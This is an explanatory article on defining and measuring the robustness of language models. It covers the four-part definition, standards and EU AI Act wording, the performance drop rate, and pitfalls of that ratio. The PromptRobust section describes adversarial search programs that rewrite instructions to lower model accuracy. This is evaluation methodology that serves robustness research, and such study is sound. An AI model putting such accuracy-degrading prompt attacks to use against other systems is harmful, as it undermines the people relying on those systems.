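# Robustness as a rate of performance decline, and other ways to define it

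## What does it mean to call a text model robust?

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps working properly when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A spam filter that lets a message through because the sender wrote "fr3e" for "free" is not robust, and neither is a chatbot that solves a sum in one wording and fails in another. Researchers often measure robustness by testing a model on ordinary inputs and on altered ones, then reporting how much of its score it loses. If the loss is small, they call the model robust.

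That loss may define robustness or be only one of several ways to measure it, depending on what the word should cover. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and found the notion "ill-defined". Some of the literature concerns attackers who craft inputs to make a model fail, and some concerns ordinary noise, such as bad lighting in a photograph. Even "performance" means accuracy in one paper and running time in another.

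### From a prompt to a score

A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Each step depends on the tokens before it, so changing a few letters in the prompt can shift the probabilities throughout the answer. A misspelt word usually splits into different tokens from the correctly spelt one, so the model receives a different input even when a human reader would overlook the mistake. Because many systems pick tokens partly at random, even an unaltered prompt can produce different answers on two runs.

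Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the rule is to compare the chosen option with the answer key. For arithmetic problems, the scoring program looks for the final number and ignores the text around it. A summary or a letter has no single right answer, so testers use human graders, a second model as grader, or a measure of similarity to a reference text. When each answer is either right or wrong, the benchmark score is the accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly.

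A perturbation is a change to the input, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an added line, that is meant to leave the task the same. Here is one question in four versions:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | A box of pencils costs 3 euros. Maria buys 4 boxes and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get? |
| Typo | A box of pencils costs 3 euros. Maria buys 4 boxse and pays wiht a 20-euro note. How much change does she get? |
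| Paraphrase | Maria hands over a 20-euro note for 4 boxes of pencils at 3 euros each. How much money does she get back? |
| Irrelevant sentence | A box of pencils costs 3 euros. Maria buys 4 boxes and pays with a 20-euro note. Her brother collects stamps. How much change does she get? |

The right answer is 8 euros every time. If the tester writes "5 boxes" instead of "4 boxes", the right answer changes, so the result is a new question rather than a perturbed one. The difference is sometimes harder to see. A typo in a digit can change the calculation, a careless paraphrase can drop a condition, and an added sentence about the brother's own pencils might make a sensible person wonder whether he is part of the problem. The tester has to check that the task stayed the same, because otherwise the model loses marks for responding correctly to a real difference.

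Clean accuracy is the share of the original questions that the model answers correctly, and perturbed accuracy is the share it answers correctly after the questions are changed. The perturbation set is all the altered versions of an input that a given definition of robustness allows. It may be small (ten listed paraphrases) or enormous (every string within three keystrokes of the original).

### Four blanks to fill

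Everyday speech attaches "robust" to one thing at a time: a robust coffee machine, a robust constitution. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this grammar misleads, because nothing is robust except in relation to something else. Their analysis has four parts. The target is the thing that must stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the limited range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the amount of movement in the target that one is willing to accept. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

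for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, α the tolerance, and d a measure of distance suited to the target. The expression "do(M) = m" comes from research on causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m instead of finding it there. The difference matters if, say, a chatbot does worse with users who spell badly. Those users may also ask harder questions, so the gap alone is poor evidence that spelling is the cause. A perturbation test changes only the spelling of the same questions, so any systematic difference in the score comes from that change.

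The tolerance depends on what the model is used for. Freiesleben and Grote accept little change in the target for a model that supports clinical decisions, and a good deal more for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A high tolerance in their vocabulary is therefore a lenient standard. The domain also needs a limit, because hardly any target is stable under every conceivable change to the modifier. If one were, the modifier would have no influence on it and the claim of robustness would be trivial.

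"The model is robust" leaves all four places empty. Two organisations could fill them for the very same text model as follows:

| Blank | A homework helper | A sorter of insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy over a set of word problems | The category given to each single claim |
| Modifier | Spelling of the question | Wording of the claim |
| Domain | Up to two typos per question | Any paraphrase that a claims officer would read as the same claim |
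| Tolerance | A loss of a few percentage points | No change |

The model could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. The second is stricter, but it also concerns individual answers rather than accuracy over a whole test. Accuracy can hold steady while individual answers flip, as long as equal numbers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A school might never notice, but two claimants with the same case would get different treatment. Freiesleben and Grote list a model's performance and its individual predictions as separate targets.

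On a strict reading, the phrase "for all m" in the formula means that a single bad change inside the domain is enough to refute robustness, whereas most benchmark reports give an average over the changes that the testers happened to try. The formula also works with an average as the target, but then the average has to be stated explicitly in the first blank. The distance d measures movement in either direction, so a model whose score jumps upward when someone adds a typo may not be robust by this definition.

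Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, start from the same analysis but define a deployed model as robust if the specified input changes do not degrade its predictive performance "below the permitted tolerance level". Improvements therefore no longer count against the model. The tolerance can also be read as a minimum level of performance rather than a limit on its decline. A mediocre model that never gets worse stays within a limit on decline but may still fall short of the minimum, while an excellent model that drops sharply may exceed the limit and still meet the minimum. Much of the disagreement over drop rates is about these same differences.

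Freiesleben and Grote argue that the four-part scheme covers the varieties of robustness in the literature, from deliberate attacks to gradual changes in the population that a model serves. This answers the sceptical view that "robustness" is an umbrella term for phenomena with no common structure. But because the scheme fits every variety, it gives no basis for choosing between them, and someone deciding whether to deploy a model still needs the four parts specified.

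### The official wording

The best-known official definition of robustness comes from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that jointly write technical standards for computing. Under this definition, a system is robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No working system meets that condition in all circumstances, and the definition doesn't specify how to measure performance or how much it may drop.

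The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal requirement but is no more exact about what it means. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds. The legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

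Tamponi and colleagues think no single general standard can do this job. They reduce the four blanks to two questions, robustness "of what" and robustness "to what", and say the answers depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. Their main example compares two medical studies. Both used the same broad kind of neural network to detect disease in images, and both compared the same score before and after perturbation. The researchers in the first study, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, attacked the classifier with six methods for crafting misleading images. Those in the second, on tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones, with no attacker involved. A good result in either study would be no evidence that a model could handle the problem tested in the other.

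The two studies that the authors picked for contrast can only illustrate the point, and both concern images, but the point extends fairly easily to text. Tamponi and colleagues note that testers can perturb text at the level of characters, words or sentences, and they mention a test for medical question-answering that adds misleading patient characteristics to the question. We can't infer how a model will handle those characteristics from how steady it is under typos.

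Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system. General standards would fix the principles and vocabulary, standards for particular domains would list the relevant perturbations, and a repository open to contributions from providers would keep tests and benchmarks up to date. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre instead wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, and expects the general ones to be clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues call that combination hardly feasible. They also cite the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies, which allows for specifications by domain and calls for at least a range of technical options where full coverage is impossible. The text of the request supports their position better than the Centre's. The practical difficulty is time, because a layered system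 requires more documents from committees that have already missed their deadline of 30 April 2025 for the general ones.

### Where the European standard stands

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act lists robustness and accuracy separately among the ten areas in which the Commission has asked for harmonised standards. Two of the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing them. Because time was short, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025 that, as an exception, they can publish an AI standard without the usual formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft goes well.

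Work on a European robustness standard seemed well advanced in early 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reports that by February a working group had finished its version of a draft called "Accuracy and robustness", numbered prEN 18229-2, and was about to submit it to the Commission ahead of the enquiry. By July, however, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" and included no robustness part among its major drafts. Robustness returned in August as a separate project. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for "Part 5: Robustness" from DIN, the German standards institute, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and a planned number, but no draft. DIN lists "Part 4: Accuracy" separately, with the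 same start date.

Because of the split, some guidance now refers to a document that no longer exists in that form. AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, offers providers a non-binding robustness guide to use until the harmonised standards arrive, and the guide singles out the old joint draft as a technical reference. There is also little sign of the domain-specific approach that Tamponi and colleagues want. The scope of the new accuracy part, as listed on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, is "not specific to any particular sector". The robustness part may differ, but it has the same parent framework and working group.

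### A draft with several measures

The international committee has made more progress. A month after *Lost in Vagueness* appeared, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft for comment on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. Voting ran until 27 April 2026, and the final text may differ. The committee kept the "any circumstances" sentence but acknowledged immediately after it that it involves several related properties.

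Under the draft, an organisation must first write down the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions it has in mind. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and a poor microphone are difficulties inside its domain, while Austrian German is outside it, and the two need separate claims. The organisation can then measure robustness in several ways. It can measure how much performance drops from expected to unexpected conditions. It can run targeted tests and count failures, for instance by swapping neighbouring characters in a sentence and checking whether the output changes, which doesn't require knowing the correct output. Or it can estimate the probability that the system violates a stated property.

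For each of these, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and context, and justify it in the documentation. Leaving the threshold to the organisation is reasonable if Freiesleben and Grote are right that tolerance depends on the application. Setting it in advance stops a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result, but not from choosing a lenient one. The requirement also leaves open which kind of measurement should count as measuring robustness, and the same model can pass on one and fail on another.

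The paper also covers cases in which the output should change. If a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a product review, a sentiment model should become more confident that the review is positive, or at least not much less confident. A text model can therefore be stable without always giving the same output, and each measure of robustness depends on a decision about what must stay the same.

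Five measures matter most for text models. The performance drop rate (PDR) is the share of a model's clean score that is lost under perturbation. Consistency is how often the output stays the same under perturbation, or how similar it stays, whether or not it is correct. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly both in their original form and under every perturbation in the set. The probability of failure is the chance that the output becomes unacceptable under a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution. A certified bound is a proven limit on how much any allowed perturbation can change the model's behaviour, although some proofs hold only with a stated statistical confidence.

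## How is robustness measured as a rate of performance decline?

The word "rate" can refer to two measurements. The performance drop rate (PDR) is the drop in score as a share of the clean score. The other rate measures how quickly the score falls as the tester adds more perturbation, such as a second and a third typo.

### The share of the score that is lost

Suppose perturbation takes Model A from 90% accuracy to 70%, and Model B from 50% to 40%. A has lost 20 percentage points and B has lost 10. The formula for the PDR is:

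PDR = 1 − (perturbed score ÷ clean score)

For Model A this gives 1 − 70/90 = 0.22, and for Model B 1 − 40/50 = 0.20. Model A loses twice as many points as Model B, but each loses about a fifth of its original score. A PDR of 0 means no decline, and a PDR of 1 means the score fell to zero. If typos raised Model B's score from 50% to 55%, its PDR would be −0.10.

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure to compare results scored on different scales. They scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, and translation by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Five points of BLEU and five points of accuracy are different quantities, so an average of the two means little. Dividing each loss by its starting score removes the units.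 The models also had very different clean scores, which was a second reason to prefer a ratio.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) put the second reason more sharply in *AgentPerturb*, arguing that without the division, a weak model can look robust simply because it has less to lose. They tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High fell from 64.0 to 54.1 on a benchmark of professional office work, and from 16.0 to 8.3 on a harder benchmark of tool use. It lost fewer points on the harder benchmark (7.7 against 9.9), but those points were nearly half of its original score, so its PDR was 0.48 there, compared with 0.15 on the office benchmark.

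The average PDR depends on whether it is calculated from average scores or by averaging individual PDRs. For the ten models on the harder benchmark, Xu and colleagues report an average loss of 26.4%, which is the percentage fall in the models' average score. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage losses gives 29.9%, because the weakest models lost the largest shares of their scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues use the second method, averaging the individual ratios.

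Other researchers soon adopted the measure. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used it for voice assistants, which must identify what a speaker wants and pick out details such as the time of an alarm. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, used it to rank methods for reducing the performance drop. Without any of these methods, word substitutions in the instructions gave an average PDR of 0.174 and character edits 0.077. The best method overall, a model fine-tuned to clean up the instruction in several passes, reduced these to 0.072 and 0.030. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from better scores on perturbed instructions rather than worse scores on clean ones. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies the same ratio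 to generated text, replacing accuracy with a score for overlap with a reference text.

### The ancestor in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition were already dividing scores to make them comparable several years earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took a standard set of photographs and damaged them in 15 ways, including fog, blur and electronic noise, at five levels of severity each. They counted errors instead of correct answers. For a classifier f and a corruption c, they defined the corruption error (CE) as:

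CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) ÷ Σ E(AlexNet, s, c)

E is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, and both sums run over the severity levels s = 1 to 5. Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, and dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline, adjusts for such differences in difficulty. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), which is usually written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

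The mCE does not isolate decline, since a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will tend to make fewer on foggy ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts each network's clean error:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] ÷ Σ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean images wrong and, averaged over the five severities, 80% of foggy ones, while a newer network gets 20% and 60% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80 = 0.75, a quarter lower than AlexNet's. But fog adds 40 percentage points to each network's error, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 40/40 = 1, which means it is no better than AlexNet at resisting fog.

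Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet and ResNet-50, even though clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100 to 76.7. The newer networks coped better with damaged images mainly because they were better at recognising images in general.

Relative corruption error and PDR both describe relative decline, but they use different denominators. Relative corruption error divides a network's drop in performance by another network's drop, while PDR divides it by the same model's clean score. In the fog example, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, a PDR of 0.67, and the newer network's falls from 80% to 40%, a PDR of 0.50. The newer network is therefore more robust by PDR, but it is no more robust by relative corruption error because both networks lose 40 points.

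### PromptRobust: the drop rate applied to instructions

Zhu, Wang and colleagues perturbed the instruction given to a model, such as one to classify film reviews as positive or negative, without changing the reviews. The same instruction accompanies every item in a dataset, so one damaging edit can cause many wrong answers. They used seven methods, which they call attacks, to produce 4,788 adversarial prompts covering eight tasks and 13 datasets. The character-level and word-level attacks are programs that try many edits and keep those that cause the most errors.

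| Attack | Change to the instruction | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | Replaces words with others that fit the context | 0.33 |
| TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 0.31 |
| Semantic | Uses instructions composed in six other languages and translated into English | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | Introduces typos and other character edits | 0.21 |
| DeepWordBug | Introduces character edits | 0.17 |
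| CheckList | Appends a random string of letters and digits | 0.12 |
| StressTest | Appends an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true" | 0.11 |

These figures come from the results tables. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which does not match the 33% in its results. The spread is also very wide. For BertAttack, the standard deviation across models, prompts and datasets is 0.34, slightly more than the average.

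The programs searched for harmful wordings, so a PDR of 0.33 doesn't mean that an ordinary change of wording lowers a model's score by a third. Zhu, Wang and colleagues did intend the results to resemble slips that real users make, and at least 85% of the people in their human study found the prompts acceptable. But they attacked only the three best-performing instructions of each type, which made the clean scores high and left them more room to fall.

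The differences between models were larger than those between attacks. The average PDR was 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large, and 0.08 for both UL2 and GPT-4. The averages for Vicuna and Llama 2 cover only nine datasets, because their output on the other four was meaningless. Running the search programs against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested it with prompts built to defeat ChatGPT. Such prompts lose much of their effect on a different model, which made GPT-4's test easier than the others. Its lower PDR therefore doesn't establish that it was more robust than ChatGPT.

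Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average PDR from about 0.33 to 0.21, which suggests that the models could partly infer the task from the examples when the instruction was damaged. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

### Brittlebench: drops in more recent models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions of established benchmarks. Its main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks and four groups of changes. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and the deletion of common words such as "of". Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question.

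A second model checked whether 2,400 altered questions from the riskiest word-level changes still had the same answers, and found only five that had lost crucial information. Three human experts reviewed a smaller sample and mostly agreed with the model's judgments. Some of the changes were substantial, though. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, which would produce far more typos than most people make in a message.

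For each group, Romanou and colleagues report the "drop" from the clean score to the score under the most damaging perturbation. The table gives these drops in percentage points for two commercial models and three of the six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), along with the PDR calculated from the word-level drop.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Word-level PDR |
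|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.22 |

GPT-5 and the small Llama 3.1-8B lost almost the same number of points to word-level changes, but this was 13% of GPT-5's score and 22% of Llama's. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, also depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a ratio. The figure seems to be Llama 3.1-8B's drop under padding, which is 21.6 percentage points, or 50% of the model's clean score.

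Reporting the worst perturbation makes losses look larger than an average would. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces, its worst word-level change, but its average loss over all six word-level changes is about 3.2. Reporting the worst case can also hide gains. Llama 3.1-8B has a drop of zero under paraphrasing because all three kinds of paraphrase improved its score, by as much as 3.2 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures are a poor guide to how it would perform with more. Depending on which benchmarks are averaged, GPT-5's word-level drop could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 points, and Claude's from 4 to 10.

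If a perturbation lowered every model's score by the same proportion, the models' order on a leaderboard would not change. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models, but not the commercial ones, on each benchmark before and after a single perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in order, from two nearly tied models swapping places to a complete reshuffle. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the rankings most. In tests without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the old and new order was 0.63 to 0.67 after this padding, compared with 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, where 1 means no change.

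Some of the most extreme drop rates came from tasks without answer options. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark that tests the model's code by running it, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, a PDR of 0.98. Models copied the broken words of the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even where the intended logic was sound. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, augmentation raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%, a PDR of −0.22.

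### Reasoning and newer models

Romanou and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly more robust. They tested three of the most damaging word-level changes and left out questions for which they could not extract an answer. Accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21% without the reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. The drop was therefore 2.38 points instead of 2.79, or about 15% smaller (the paper gives 17%), and PDR fell from 0.030 to 0.026.

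Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite in a newer model. In 10% of the words, they replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. GPT-5.4's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off (a PDR of 0.10) and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high (a PDR of 0.16). These runs used samples of only 100 questions, and a built-in reasoning mode differs from a prompt that asks for reasoning. Together, the two studies give little support to the idea that more reasoning reliably makes a model more robust to typos.

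*AgentPerturb* covers two successors to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It changes one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removes information, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error, which makes 12 combinations.

On the office-work benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 (a PDR of 0.06) and Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.0 to 68.2 (0.16). On the tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 5 declined slightly less, with a PDR of 0.12 compared with 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All ten models lost some performance on both benchmarks, and a high clean score did not guarantee a small drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on office work, 88.0, but also the largest drop, to 47.0.

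These numbers are not directly comparable with those from typo tests. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, and some of the edits remove or falsify information that the agent needs. The goal stays the same and can still be reached, but the agent has to ask a simulated user for any missing information. A low PDR here partly reflects how readily the agent asks questions, which is useful in an assistant but is a different skill from understanding misspelled words.

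A test on computer code also shows that a clean score may predict little about robustness. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% at predicting what the original programs would do. On the paper's measure of change under perturbation, GPT-5.2 scored −19.52 and Gemini 3 Pro scored +0.25.

### The loss per added typo

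A single drop rate describes one strength of perturbation. To find out how quickly performance declines, the tester has to repeat the test at several strengths and plot the scores. The intensity slope is the score lost per added unit of perturbation:

Intensity slope = (score at lower intensity − score at higher intensity) ÷ units added

Here are two imaginary models with the same accuracy at both ends of the range:

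| Typos per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a sudden fall | 90% | 88% | 60% | 58% |
| Model with a steady fall | 90% | 79% | 69% | 58% |

Both models lose 32 points over three typos, an average slope of 10.7 points per typo, and both have a PDR of 0.36 at three typos. But the first model loses almost no accuracy at the first typo and then 28 points at the second, while the other loses 10 or 11 points at each typo. The first model is therefore better for people who seldom make more than one typo per question (88% against 79%) and worse for people who usually make two (60% against 69%).

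A common remedy is to report the area under the curve, which uses every measured point and not just the two ends. The tester averages each pair of neighbouring scores and adds the averages. This gives 89 + 74 + 59 = 222 for the sudden fall and 84.5 + 74 + 63.5 = 222 for the steady fall. The area can separate a model that loses most of its accuracy early from one that loses it late. A model scoring 90, 60, 59 and 58, for example, would have an area of only 193. But the sudden fall's nine-point advantage at one typo exactly cancels its nine-point disadvantage at two, so its area matches that of the steady fall. Hendrycks and Dietterich's sum over five severities can hide differences in the same way.

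Even the slope depends on how one calculates it. A least-squares line fitted to all four data points, the usual method, falls by 12.4 points per typo for the first model and 10.6 for the second. Publishing the whole curve, or at least the largest loss at any single step, is safer.

In practice, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on the kind of perturbation. Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with increasing numbers of edits per prompt. Typos lowered accuracy almost steadily. Padding had less regular effects. Added spaces and line breaks often left accuracy stable or mildly fluctuating, while quotation marks caused sharper falls at higher intensities. A slope is a fair summary of the effect of typos, but for padding it would depend heavily on which two points the tester compared.

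Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured how accuracy changed in four smaller open-weight models when typos altered 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 74% on clean prompts to below 40% at the highest rate. The decline was continuous but not linear. On GSM8K, swapping neighbouring letters lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points for each additional 1% of words altered up to the 10% level, and by about 1.7 points from there to 30%. Wrong-key typos lowered it by about 1.3 points over the first range and 1.8 over the second. Filler words such as "um" made almost no difference at any level, even though they also lengthened the prompt.

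Other studies mostly find that more typos do more harm. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that scores fall on every type of task as the typo rate rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. At a rate of 0.1, Qwen models lost about a tenth of their score on a reading test but almost nothing on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French, Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy at the high typo setting than at the low one.

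The intensity slope also requires a unit that can be counted. Typos can be counted, but there is no natural way to say that one paraphrase is twice as strong as another, and a slope of two points per typo cannot be compared with two points per line break. Mixed perturbations are even harder to measure. When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of change in succession to the questions given to Qwen3-8B, some pairs cut its accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change alone, and reversing the order could change the result substantially.

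## When does the drop rate give the wrong verdict?

Perturbation takes Model A from 90% to 70% accuracy and Model B from 50% to 40%. By PDR, Model B is slightly more robust, yet anyone who sends perturbed questions to both models will get far more right answers from Model A. Suppose that every question in the test has four answer options. Five common calculations then disagree about which model is more robust:

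| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 20 | 10 | B | Net loss of right answers per 100 questions |
| PDR | 0.22 | 0.20 | B | Share of the clean score that disappears |
| Cohen's h | 0.52 | 0.20 | B | Size of the change on a scale of statistical detectability |
| Perturbed accuracy | 70% | 40% | A | Chance of a right answer to a perturbed question |
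| PDR corrected for guessing | 0.31 | 0.40 | A | Share of the score above random guessing that disappears |

### The arithmetic behind the disagreement

Someone who already runs Model A and wants to know how much typos lower its accuracy would look at the points lost. The PDR divides that loss by the clean score, which gives almost the same result for both models. Perturbed accuracy, which needs no further calculation, matters most to someone choosing between the two models for users whose messages look like the perturbed questions.

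A model that knows nothing can still score about 25% on a four-option test by picking at random, and perturbation can't make random picking any worse. A common correction subtracts this guessing score from both accuracies:

Corrected PDR = 1 − (perturbed score − guessing score) ÷ (clean score − guessing score)

For Model A this gives 1 − 45/65 = 0.31, and for Model B it gives 1 − 15/25 = 0.40. Model B's clean score was only 25 points above random guessing, and it lost 10 of those points.

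The correction depends on the number of options. With ten options, the guessing score is 10% and the two models tie exactly, at 1 − 60/80 = 0.25 and 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. With two options, Model B's clean score equals the 50% guessing score, so the denominator is zero and the corrected PDR is undefined. If the models have to write the answer themselves, as in most arithmetic tests, guesses are almost never correct and Model B again has the lower PDR. The correction also assumes that a model picks evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know the answer, which isn't true of a model that prefers the first option or can rule out two of the four.

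Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the PDR with Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√perturbed score) − 2 arcsin(√clean score)

The scores run from 0 to 1, and a negative h means a decline. For Model A, h is 1.98 − 2.50 = −0.52, and for Model B it is 1.37 − 1.57 = −0.20. The table leaves out the minus signs. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance. By the usual rule of thumb, ignoring the sign, an h between 0.2 and 0.5 is small and one between 0.5 and 0.8 is medium, so Model A's decline is medium and Model B's is barely large enough to count as small.

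### When the clean score is close to zero

A PDR can't be higher than 1, because a model can't lose more than its whole score, but a PDR has no lower limit. If a model's score rises from 2% to 40%, its PDR is −19, and a few values like that can dominate an average.

This happened in *PromptRobust*, when Zhu and colleagues took damaged instructions built to defeat one model and tried them on another. Instructions that the BertAttack program had built against Flan-T5-large gave Vicuna an average PDR of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, that average means the damaged instructions more than doubled Vicuna's score. Yet when the same program attacked Vicuna directly, the average PDR was 0.84, the worst of any model.

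The paper describes a similar value in the same table as an unanticipated improvement in Vicuna's performance, but a likelier explanation is that the clean scores, which are the denominators in the PDR, were small. On clean instructions, Vicuna averaged 12.9% on a task with three possible labels and 15.3% on MMLU, a four-option exam. Both scores are below chance, perhaps because many of its answers named no valid option. Its clean scores also varied by seven or eight points from one instruction to the next, so some were probably close to zero. For the other models, whose clean scores were mostly much higher, the average PDRs in the transfer tests all lay between −0.13 and 0.18.

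A made-up example with ten instructions can produce numbers like Vicuna's. Suppose that damage lowers the score on nine of them from 40% to 20%, a PDR of 0.5 each, and raises the score on the tenth from 2% to 40%, a PDR of −19. The average PDR is −1.45 and the standard deviation is 5.85, although nine of the ten scores fell by half. Adding up the scores before dividing gives 1 − 220/362 = 0.39, a substantial decline.

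Adding first is therefore safer, but it only works for scores in the same unit, so it can't be used for *PromptRobust*'s mix of tasks. The alternative is to exclude models with very low clean scores. Zhu and colleagues excluded several, including Dolly, which scored 0.53% at spotting duplicate questions, but they kept Vicuna. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and correcting for guessing makes the problem of low clean scores worse by shrinking the denominator. On a four-option test, a model that falls from 30% to 28% has a corrected PDR of 0.40, the same as Model B's.

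The problem is most severe when testers calculate a PDR for each question separately, comparing the original wording, which scores either 0 or 1, with several variants. Ackerman and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 wrongly said that the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but answered correctly when the same question appeared in capital letters. Calculating the PDR for that question requires dividing by zero. Analysts usually leave such questions out, which Ackerman and colleagues warn can bias the average. With right-or-wrong scoring, the bias can only be upward, because the omitted questions are the only ones on which perturbation could have helped. The average of the rest can never be negative.

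Even when the ratio is defined, a gain and a loss of the same size give PDRs of different magnitudes. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a PDR of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7.

### When the clean score is too high

The clean score can also be misleadingly high. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on text from the web, so a model may have seen the test questions and answers during training. Researchers call this contamination.

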